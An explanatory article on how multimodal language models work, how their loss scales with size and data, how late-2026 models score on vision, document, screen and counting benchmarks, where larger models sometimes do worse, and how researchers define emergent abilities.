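# Large multimodal language models: abilities that appear with scale, and what they mean for safety evaluation

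## What is a multimodal large language model, and what does it mean to scale one?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. A multimodal large language model also accepts at least one other kind of input, usually images. Many current models also take sound, video or screenshots. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. The approach grew out of automatic image captioning. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that had learned to match 400 million images with their captions, and from 2022 research groups began attaching image networks like CLIP to existing language models. GPT-4V brought multimodal models to a wide public in 2023.

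Developers improve these models largely by scaling them, which means making them bigger and training them on more data. They can predict some results of scaling fairly well and others poorly. This matters for safety because a developer who cannot predict a larger model's abilities will have trouble deciding which dangers to test for before release.

### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a station departure board and asks which platform the 9:40 leaves from. The software first resizes the picture and cuts it into small square patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 patches per image. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 196 pixels.

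A vision encoder processes these lists. It is a separate neural network, usually a transformer, in which each element of a sequence draws information from the others through a mechanism called attention. The encoder still outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, but the vector for the patch with the digit 4 can now also reflect that the digit is in a column of platform numbers.

The language model cannot use these image vectors directly, because its own vectors have a different length and come from different training. A connector, often one or two layers of weights, converts them. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token also gets a vector. The software places the image and text vectors in one sequence, and the language model treats both as tokens. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "4"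 has the highest probability, the software will normally print it, add it to the sequence and run the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models from Google. The two smallest models use a vision encoder with 150 million parameters, and all but one of the larger models use an encoder with 550 million. Depending on the setting, an image can take up at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. A lower limit saves computation but may make small text, such as the print on a departure board, unreadable. The two smallest models also have an audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond chunks, so ten seconds of speech becomes 250 chunks. Models typically receive video as a series of still frames.

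Most of these models write only text, but some also generate images or sound. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained a single model that predicts text token by token and produces images by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in 25 steps. Another approach is to convert images and sound into discrete codes, so that a model predicts the next code just as it predicts the next word. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, used this approach, with 40 codes for each second of audio.

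### Late and early fusion

Late fusion joins a trained vision encoder to a trained language model, then trains the pair further on images and text. It saves a lot of money because both parts already exist. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, call it the dominant approach but object that the two parts learned separately, from different data and towards different objectives.

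In early fusion, developers train one model on all modalities from the start. Many such models have no vision encoder, and a single layer of weights converts raw image patches into vectors for the language model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual recipe, in which patches and text tokens alternate in one sequence and the model is trained to predict only the text. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no encoder, unlike the rest of its family. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) lists it and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large encoder-free models with public weights that handle text, sound and images together.

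Authors use "early fusion" and "late fusion" in different ways. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) defines them by architecture and adds "mid-fusion", in which image features enter at the model's intermediate layers. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) distinguishes them by timing. All its models have a pretrained vision encoder, and "early" means that images are present from the first step of the language model's training. Shukor's group uses "late fusion" for a model with a separate vision encoder, even when neither part was pretrained. So a claim that early fusion beats late fusion may be about having a separate vision encoder, when images enter training, or the advantage of starting with pretrained parts.

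### Training, loss and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model predicts each next token in a very large body of data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, this value is 0 when the probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Researchers usually report the loss on data that they kept out of training.

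Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N usually counts only the active parameters.

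A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and may not answer questions at all. When Liew's group asked such models yes-or-no questions about images, the answers drifted between always "Yes" and always "No", whatever the image showed. Developers address this in post-training, where they train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers, and often follow up with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses compute that C does not include. Two models with the same N and D can therefore perform quite differently as products.

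### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute. The most common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pretraining. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find the constants A and B and the exponents a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to the results. A larger exponent makes its term shrink faster as the model or dataset grows.

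As an example with invented numbers, let E = 1.8, A = 300, B = 1,200, and a = b = 1/3. A model with 1 billion parameters and 64 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.8 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 2.40. Now suppose the developer has 64 times as much compute. If all of it goes into a larger model, with 64 billion parameters, the size term falls to 0.075 and the loss to 2.175. If the developer instead makes both the model and the data eight times larger, each term falls to 0.15 and the loss to 2.10. The balanced plan is better because enlarging only the model leaves the data term at 0.30. A further 64-fold increase in compute, split the same way, would reduce the loss only to 1.95, which is half as large a reduction as the first.

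### The native multimodal study

Researchers had established laws of this form for text. Shukor's group, at Apple and Sorbonne University, tested whether these laws also hold for models trained from scratch on images and text, and whether a separate vision encoder helps. They trained 457 models with roughly 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters. The standard data mixture was 45% image captions, 45% interleaved documents (web pages with images between the paragraphs) and 10% plain text. In the early-fusion models, a single linear layer fed image patches to the language model. The late-fusion models had a vision encoder, which also started from random weights.

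The two designs had almost the same loss at equal compute. Loss fell with compute C in proportion to C^-0.0492 for early fusion and C^-0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% for both. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. It also trained faster, used less memory and needed fewer parameters for the same loss.

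The formula fitted the text, caption and interleaved data well, with somewhat different constants. For early fusion they were:

| Test data | E | a (size) | b (data) | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 1.569 | 0.311 | 0.339 | -0.061 | 13% |
| Interleaved documents | 1.966 | 0.297 | 0.338 | -0.046 | 10% |
| Plain text | 2.222 | 0.308 | 0.338 | -0.042 | 9% |

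The last column follows from the compute exponents. Captions improve fastest. Text improves slowest, and Shukor and colleagues suspect this is because it made up only a tenth of the training data. They also repeated the study with four mixtures of data, and the size exponent a ranged from 0.253 to 0.328 and the data exponent b from 0.335 to 0.354. The differences in a may not mean much, because when the group refitted the law to random resamples of its runs, a had a standard deviation of 0.10, which is more than its whole range across mixtures.

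They tested the law by predicting the loss of models with 8 billion parameters, larger than any used to fit it. The predictions were good, with an average error of 0.55%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that lowering it by that much would take about 12% more compute.

The two designs perform equally well when trained from scratch, but most developers don't train that way. The group also compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch needed under 100 billion multimodal tokens to match the other on captions, but up to a trillion on text and interleaved documents. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested the value of a pretrained vision encoder more directly by comparing 11 pairs of models with and without one. Text loss was nearly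 identical. On multimodal data, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss at the largest budget in the fit. The gap narrowed with scale, and Chen and colleagues extrapolate that it closes at around 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, far below the roughly 10^25 that they estimate for Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model. That figure is an average over topics, and they expect encoder-free models to catch up early on science questions and much later on captions, screens and text inside images.

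The same study shows that a scaling law can be smooth even when models improve abruptly during training. The multimodal loss of the encoder-free models fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of attention that went to image tokens in one middle layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645 during the drop. Chen's group suspects a feedback loop, in which image vectors improve only when text tokens attend to them, and text tokens attend to them only once they are useful. The scaling law was smooth because all the runs used to fit it had already passed this point.

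### How far the constants travel

Other groups find the same general form but with different constants. If the aim is to lower text loss with ten times the compute, the fits of Shukor's group imply making the model about 3.4 times larger, those of Wu and colleagues about 4.5 times, and those of Chen's group about 2.7 times, with the rest of the compute going into data. These results could all be right, because the architectures, data and ways of counting parameters differ. A developer therefore has to refit the constants for each new setup rather than take them from a paper, as Liew and colleagues say of their own law.

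In 268 training runs with text, images and audio, Khandelwal and colleagues found that text and images benefit most when model size and data grow in balance, while audio benefits more from larger models. Images interfered strongly with learning audio, but audio barely interfered with text or images. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, report that vision needs far more data than language. The two groups may disagree because Tong's image loss measures how well the model removes noise, while Khandelwal's measures how well it predicts discrete codes.

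Khandelwal's group also predicted nine losses in three new runs, and eight of the predictions were within 2.6% of the measured value. The prediction that missed was for the text loss of a text-only model that continued training on a mixture of mostly images and sound. That loss rose sharply when the data changed and did not settle.

### Loss and particular tasks

Loss is therefore fairly predictable, as long as the larger run resembles the smaller ones. Success on a given task is less predictable, because loss is an average over millions of tokens, and the answer to the question about the 9:40 depends on one of them. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at the wording of captions while its guesses at platform numbers remain as poor as before.

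Liew's group observed a gap of this kind. They trained models on the same 56 billion tokens and varied only when images were introduced. In models with 1 billion parameters, withholding images for a little over the first two fifths of training lowered caption loss from 0.966 to 0.903. Accuracy on MME, a benchmark of short questions about images, rose only from 0.706 to 0.709. Across the schedules, the correlation between caption loss and scores on three image benchmarks changed sign between the smaller and larger models. In the larger model, scores did rise when caption loss and text loss fell together, so loss still has some use as a guide. All these models are small, and the link might be stronger at larger scale.

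Shukor's group found better agreement between loss and task performance. After fine-tuning, their early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on questions about images and their late-fusion model 46.8%, which matched their ranking by loss. They still list how loss translates into task performance as an open question. An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Such abilities would be the hardest to forecast, because the average loss could keep falling smoothly while they appeared.

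## What can current models do with images, video, sound and screens, and where do they fail?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site that compiled the developers' announcements, dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. The Gemini 4 models take text, images, sound, video and PDF files. Fable 5.2 takes only text and images, and replies only in text. Carbon also cannot generate images or sound.

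The best models of late 2026 can answer most university-level questions about figures, find a small button on a crowded screen and write code for computer-aided design. But they also miscount objects and misread words that most adults would get right. Developers publish many of the available scores and choose which tests to include, so it matters who ran each test.

### Expert questions, charts and documents

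MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions with diagrams, tables, photographs and other images. Google's own table from November 2025 lists Gemini 3 Pro's scores as 81.0% on MMMU-Pro and 81.4% on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about complex charts. Kellogg (2025) copied the table from a page that is now offline. Both figures are a year old, and OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes neither test. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, but most questions in that exam have no image.

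Long documents are harder than single figures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Agentpedia, a secondary source, the model scored 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro, which uses questions about scanned US Treasury bulletins, and 29.8% on GDP.pdf, which uses dense professional PDFs. In both tests the model must first find the right page and table, so it may answer wrongly even if it reads charts well.

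### Scientific images

The best independent evidence on the newest models concerns scientific images and comes from *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark by Handshake AI. It has 161 tasks, such as reading a gel or checking the controls in a cell-sorting experiment. The models work inside a harness (the software around a model in a test) that lets them run code and crop, enlarge or redraw the image. Each model attempts each task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct.

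On 6 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64% (103 of 161 tasks), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 59%. Each of these scores has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so the five models could easily rank differently on another set of tasks. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon came out after these results.

The strict scoring rule separates models that would otherwise look alike. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solves only 45% in all three. It gets about 30% of the tasks right in some attempts and wrong in others, compared with about 12% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis chose the rule because scientists cannot rely on a result that changes from run to run.

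The models approached one task very differently. They had to estimate the weight of the protein in spot 22 using the vertical axis of a gel image, where proteins are separated by weight. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image, looked at it and answered correctly after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the marker bands, drew reference lines and calculated that the faint spot was at about 48.7 kilodaltons, while the printed label "22" next to it was at about 53. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed images 20 times and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it had measured the position of the label.

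Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scores about the same, so more inspection does not reliably help. The cost per task ranges from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. Because the models can measure pixels with code, the test also measures how well they combine vision with tools, and a model with weak direct vision can partly compensate by measuring carefully.

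### Video and speech

There is less public evidence on video and speech. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6% on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra includes no test of video or speech.

Accepting audio files does not show how well a model transcribes accented speech, follows two people talking at once or detects sarcasm. A model that accepts sound also may not produce it. Carbon does not support Google's Live API, its interface for real-time conversation, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has a separate group for models that generate images, music and video. A user who speaks to a product and hears it reply may therefore be using several models, and a score for one does not measure the others.

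### Operating a computer

To operate a computer, a model receives screenshots and replies with clicks and keystrokes, which software carries out. ScreenSpot-Pro tests one part of this skill by giving the model a screenshot of professional software and an instruction, then asking it to point to the right element. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. A year earlier, Google reported 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

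Developers also test whole tasks, because accuracy on single clicks is not enough to predict how often a model will finish one. A model that hit the right element 92.7% of the time and could never correct a mistake would get ten clicks in a row right in about 47% of attempts. In practice, a model can look at the screen again and retry, and most buttons are easier to find than those in ScreenSpot-Pro.

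OSWorld tests whether models can complete whole tasks on a working desktop. On OSWorld-Verified, an older version, Agentpedia lists a score of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, averaged over five runs with one attempt per task. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75.

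Those three numbers are partial scores, which give credit for the parts of a task that the model completed. A full-completion score counts only fully completed tasks, so it can rank models differently. Suppose every task has ten checks. A model that passes eight checks on every task has a partial score of 80% and a full-completion score of 0%, while a model that passes every check on half of the tasks and none on the rest scores 50% on both. Which score matters depends on the work. A form that is 80% complete may be good enough if someone checks it afterward, but a payment sent to the wrong account is useless.

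The settings also differ. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. It says its figures for Claude follow the official settings, not the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1. Vellum, a software company, notes that Fable 5.1's result on OSWorld 2.0 comes in two versions. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin. That is almost 17 points above OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra. However, the benchmark version is different and the scoring may be too, so the gap does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at operating a computer.

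### Drawing and transcribing through code

A model that writes only text can produce a drawing by writing a program that draws it. BenchCAD tests this for computer-aided design, where code can specify the exact shape of a part. OpenAI reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable's score comes from a test with three modifications.

To read sheet music, a model must turn a picture into symbols that a program can play. OpenAI tested this on string quartets, scoring each transcription as one minus the normalised edit distance, a measure of how many corrections it would need. A perfect transcription scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. OpenAI ran the tests itself and did not explain in its announcement what caused the difference.

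### How a model can answer without the image

High scores on image questions do not always require good vision. If a test shows a photograph of a banana and asks what colour it is, a model that never receives the photograph will answer "yellow" and usually be right. The text of a physics question may already give every mass and angle in the diagram. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question may be implausible enough to rule out without the image. The model may also have seen the question and its answer during training.

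Such shortcuts raise the score of a model with poor vision. If a model can answer a share s of the questions correctly from the text alone, and a share v of the rest using the image, its total score is s + (1 - s)v. With s = 0.4 and v = 0.5, it scores 70%, although it correctly answers only half of the questions that depend on the image.

The simplest way to check whether a benchmark depends on its images is to remove them and see how far the score falls. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which introduced the VisReason benchmark, reports a test that replaced the images with written descriptions. Qwen-VL-Max wrote the descriptions, and Qwen3-VL-32B answered the questions from them alone. Its score fell by less than 6.35% on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista (a test of mathematics with figures), but by 48.12% on VisReason. The 48.12% must be a relative fall, because a reasoning version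 of Qwen3-VL-32B scores only 22.1% on VisReason with the images.

The small fall in scores on MMMU-Pro suggests that a paragraph of text can hold most of what the questions require from the image. It doesn't show that a model could answer them with no information from the image, because the description supplies some. A model given that paragraph can rely on its knowledge and its ability to reason in words, both of which are strong. It cannot do the same with a picture puzzle that depends on the exact position of forty small shapes.

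### Tasks that people find easy

Several groups have built tests of vision that need little knowledge. One was BabyVision, which covers visual skills that people have before they learn to speak. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions with short answers, each about one image. A question had to pass five checks:

1. The wording is clear, including such details as whether to count objects that the edge of the image cuts off.
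2. There is only one correct answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer, without outside knowledge.
4. Three people answered the question independently, and all of them were right.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text alone.

After these checks, the group removed the questions that models could already solve, so low scores on HumanSightBench partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Even if models could answer 95% of all easy visual questions, they would still score very low on a benchmark made mostly from the other 5%. Selection also raised the human scores, because a question that one of the three people got wrong had to be changed or removed. The gap between people and models is therefore wider than it would be on a random sample of easy questions. Su and colleagues say that the scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

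The researchers tested eight models, none from Google or Anthropic. Each model had three attempts at each question, and one correct answer was enough to pass, a measure called pass@3. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the models and some of the 21 abilities.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 65.6 | 63.9 | 37.2 | 42.2 |
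| Recognising grids | 92.6 | 63.0 | 54.3 | 29.6 |
| Recognising shapes | 89.9 | 84.2 | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| Tracing lines | 84.0 | 80.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 |
| Reading charts | 78.7 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 39.4 |
| Recognising characters | 53.9 | 66.9 | 19.6 | 58.7 |
| Recognising text content | 45.3 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| Counting | 27.5 | 22.9 | 10.7 | 13.0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% on HumanSightBench and 63% on VIALS-AA, but these scores are not directly comparable because VIALS-AA requires three correct answers out of three. Under that rule, the model's HumanSightBench score could only stay the same or fall.

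Comparing models on the same questions is more informative than looking at the absolute scores. GPT-6 Astra traces lines correctly three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least some of these weaknesses are disappearing. But it trails Kimi K2.6 on characters, a model with public weights that scores far lower overall. Counting is the weakest ability for most of the models, and none of the eight exceeds 27.5% on it. The published percentages imply about 131 counting questions, of which the best model solved about 36 in at least one of three attempts. In an earlier round of results, 61.8% of the counting questions were solved by none of the eight models, compared with 16.0% of all questions.

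Some of the counting questions would be tedious for a person too. In one, the task is to count the rings in a picture that have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the correct answer is 106. Over three attempts each, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and Kimi K2.6 answered 20, 18 and 16, even though their written reasoning described the rings region by region with coordinates. The human annotators could zoom into the original image, but the models could not in this test. In VIALS-AA, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the gel before it answered. A model with tools might well count better.

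Other errors look like the text-only shortcut, even though the models were given the image. In one picture, a jagged speech bubble contains the made-up word "cirto". In all three attempts, four leading models each gave the expected word instead, "grito", Spanish for "shout". In another picture, a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and all four models answered every time that it was looking at the viewer. Su and colleagues present these as examples and do not claim to know how common such errors are or what causes them inside the model.

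Two other benchmarks compare models with people and do not report removing solved questions. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks, including reading clocks, following tangled lines and fitting jigsaw pieces. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.51. GPT-5 was weakest at following lines and searching in order, where it scored 48.00 and the children averaged 95.78. When a picture showed an unusual number of legs or fingers, such as a cat with five legs, the models tended to give the usual number.

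The VisReason benchmark has 1,505 questions, some of them from Chinese civil service exams. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5%, while people averaged 71.4%. The gap is largest in a spot-the-difference task, where people scored 77.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 4.8%. The model must draw a box around each difference, and a box counts only if its overlap with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Some of the failures may therefore come from inaccurate boxes rather than missed differences. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matches people at identifying where a photograph was taken, scoring 76.0% to their 80.0%. Some tasks are hard for people, who solved only 45.6% of the Sudoku puzzles.

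These results suggest that the gap in HumanSightBench is real, though smaller than its scores imply. However, they come from older models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI plans to withdraw from its API in December 2026. VisReason also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort to save money, which probably lowered their scores. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1% at low effort and 33.2% at high effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HumanSightBench, so running KidVis again with the November models could give quite different results.

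### Does a larger model do better?

Larger models usually do better on average. Scores rise with size across the four sizes of Gemma 4 that Google DeepMind reports and the five sizes of Qwen3-VL that VisReason tests. On smaller perceptual tests, scores rise less consistently with size, as the table shows. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Test | Model family | Scores from smallest to largest |
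|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemma 4 | 44.2% (E2B), 52.6% (E4B), 73.8% (26B, 4B active), 76.9% (31B) |
| VisReason | Qwen3-VL Thinking | 3.7% (2B), 19.0% (8B), 20.0% (30B, 3B active), 22.1% (32B), 26.7% (235B, 22B active) |
| KidVis | Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4B), 38.6 (8B), 36.3 (30B) |
| KidVis | InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4B), 30.3 (8B), 34.1 (14B), 33.8 (38B) |
| KidVis | LLaVA-Next | 23.8 (8B), 30.1 (72B), 29.8 (110B) |

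Scores depend on more than model size. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% on MMMU-Pro, while Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model, which had better training and reasoned before each answer, scored 76.9%.

The KidVis data are too weak to support what Wang and colleagues call a "Scaling Law Paradox", or their suggestion that a larger language model overthinks simple visual tasks. With 500 questions, a difference of 2.3 points between two models can easily arise by chance. The Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters is also probably a mixture of experts with only 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 8-billion model has. LLaVA-Next did improve by 6 points between its smallest and middle sizes. KidVis can show that the larger open models it tested remained far below the children, but not that size has stopped helping.

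*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. It tested 19 models from four families with public weights: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight established benchmarks, which sort their questions into subtasks such as jigsaws or organic chemistry. The study compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask with at least 20 questions.

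Saxena's group compared models question by question and counted a case of inverse scaling whenever the smaller model answered at least 5 more questions correctly than the larger one. On the 150 jigsaw questions in the BLINK benchmark, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 45 that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, while the larger model correctly answered 9 that the smaller one got wrong. The smaller model therefore led by 36 questions, scoring 84.0% against 60.0%.

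Inverse scaling appeared in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, while the larger model was ahead in 74.8%. The cases were concentrated in particular skills. On BLINK, which includes many questions that require comparing several images, the rate was 14.4%. Thirteen subtasks showed inverse scaling in at least three model families, and one of them, reasoning about a scene from several viewpoints, showed it in all four.

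Some of the 375 cases are probably noise, because the group searched thousands of comparisons and kept those with a large enough gap, and some large gaps arise by chance. Only 133 of the cases have a p-value below 0.05, even before correction for the number of tests. When the group asked the models to reason step by step, the smaller model kept a net lead of 5 or more in only 96 of the 375 cases, and the direction reversed in 101. Part of this change would happen on any second measurement, since the group had selected the cases for their large gaps. The six largest cases on BLINK are harder to dismiss, because they persisted under every reordering of the answer options that the group tried.

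The cases also don't show that additional parameters caused the decline. Models with the same family name may differ in their vision encoders, training data and fine-tuning. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model in the jigsaw example is a mixture of experts and has fewer active parameters than the 4-billion-parameter model that beat it. Excluding mixture-of-experts models leaves 193 cases, so those models explain only part of the pattern. The effect is rarer when the gap in size is very large. When Saxena and colleagues compared the smallest model in each family with the largest, the smaller one did better in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

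Counting can also get worse as models grow. Saxena's group points out that in the Qwen3-VL developers' report, scores on a counting benchmark fall from 88.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 84.9% for the 4-billion and 80.5% for the 8-billion. Outside researchers cannot run the same analysis on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, because their developers do not publish parameter counts. Saxena's study also switched reasoning off, whereas Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers and GPT-6.2 Astra has no setting without reasoning. Such reversals may therefore be less common in these two models, though this is a guess based on the step-by-step experiment.

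Inverse scaling is the rarer problem. More often, a larger model gets the same questions wrong as a smaller one. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model the same pictures at several sizes, up to 8K resolution, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/R^b

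This is the scaling law for training loss with two changes. L is now the share of questions the model answers wrongly, and R, the number of image tokens the model receives, replaces the amount of training data. N is the size of the language model alone, and E is again the part of L that scaling cannot remove. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in error across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size.

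The group then followed each question through all sizes of a model series. Accuracy was above 90% in 20.0% of these cases, between 20% and 90% in 49.4%, and below 20% in the remaining 30.7%. Larger models or sharper images helped a good deal in the middle range, where the probability that a model gave to the correct option rose by 0.239 between the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the settings. In the lowest range, it rose by only 0.014.

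Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so an average below 20% suggests that something leads the models to a particular wrong answer. The cause might be a shortcut like the one that turned "cirto" into "grito", or an error in the answer key. When three members of Saxena's group checked 127 questions on which a smaller model had beaten a larger one, they judged 15.7% to be ambiguous or wrongly marked. Some of the 30.7% may therefore be due to faults in the tests.

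E, the predicted error rate of an infinitely large model, depends more on the skill a question requires than on the kind of image. The required skill explained 36.67% of the variance in E, while the setting, such as indoor scenes or satellite images, explained 7.84%. E was mostly near zero for reading text and identifying objects. For questions that required reasoning about a whole satellite image, E was 0.78, so the fit predicts that even an infinitely large model would get about four fifths of them wrong. This prediction goes far beyond the data, because the largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters.

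Higher-resolution images can help where a larger model does not, depending on the model's design. As resolution increases, QwenVL models receive many more image tokens, while InternVL models receive only a few more. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed amount of computation, QwenVL gains most from more image tokens and InternVL gains most from a larger language model.

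## What is an emergent ability, and which have been found in multimodal training?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) proposed the usual definition of an emergent ability: one that only larger models have and that nobody could predict from smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of examples from text-only models. In each example, scores stay near the level of random guessing as scale increases, then climb well above it.

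One example is the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until their score began to rise at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. In Google's LaMDA models, it began to rise only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOPs. So the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expect that better data could lower it. A model just past the threshold may still be poor at the task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

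Experts have misjudged emergent abilities. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, which has the same kind of design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

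Small models can show signs of an ability before their scores improve. On six of the tasks, Wei's group found that models assigned increasing probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed close to chance. Researchers still dispute how many of the jumps come from the way answers are scored.

### Other meanings of the word

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found that most researchers use Wei's definition, but several others are also in use.

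Some authors call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues list legal reasoning and solving analogies among the abilities that researchers have claimed on this basis. These claims are hard to check, because the training data may contain thousands of relevant examples that nobody has noticed. Other authors use the word for anything that surprised them, but surprise depends on the observer. A developer who has watched a model improve for months may expect an ability that surprises its first users.

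Krakauer's group wants to reserve the word for a stricter meaning from the study of complex systems. A litre of water contains an enormous number of molecules, but an engineer can predict how it flows from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without following any molecule. The equivalent in a neural network would be a fairly simple internal structure that explains an ability and lets researchers predict the model's behaviour without tracking individual weights. The group lists five kinds of evidence and expects at least some of them to be present:

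1. The system organises itself in a new way as it grows.
2. It changes abruptly, and the change brings a new organisation.
3. The model forms compressed representations and uses them.
4. It finds a small set of building blocks that can encode many different cases.
5. Abilities from one task help it to solve different tasks.

In this sense, an emergent ability can develop gradually, and a sudden jump in performance isn't necessarily emergence. For example, a program may be useless until its programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but this isn't emergence because the programmer just finished writing it.

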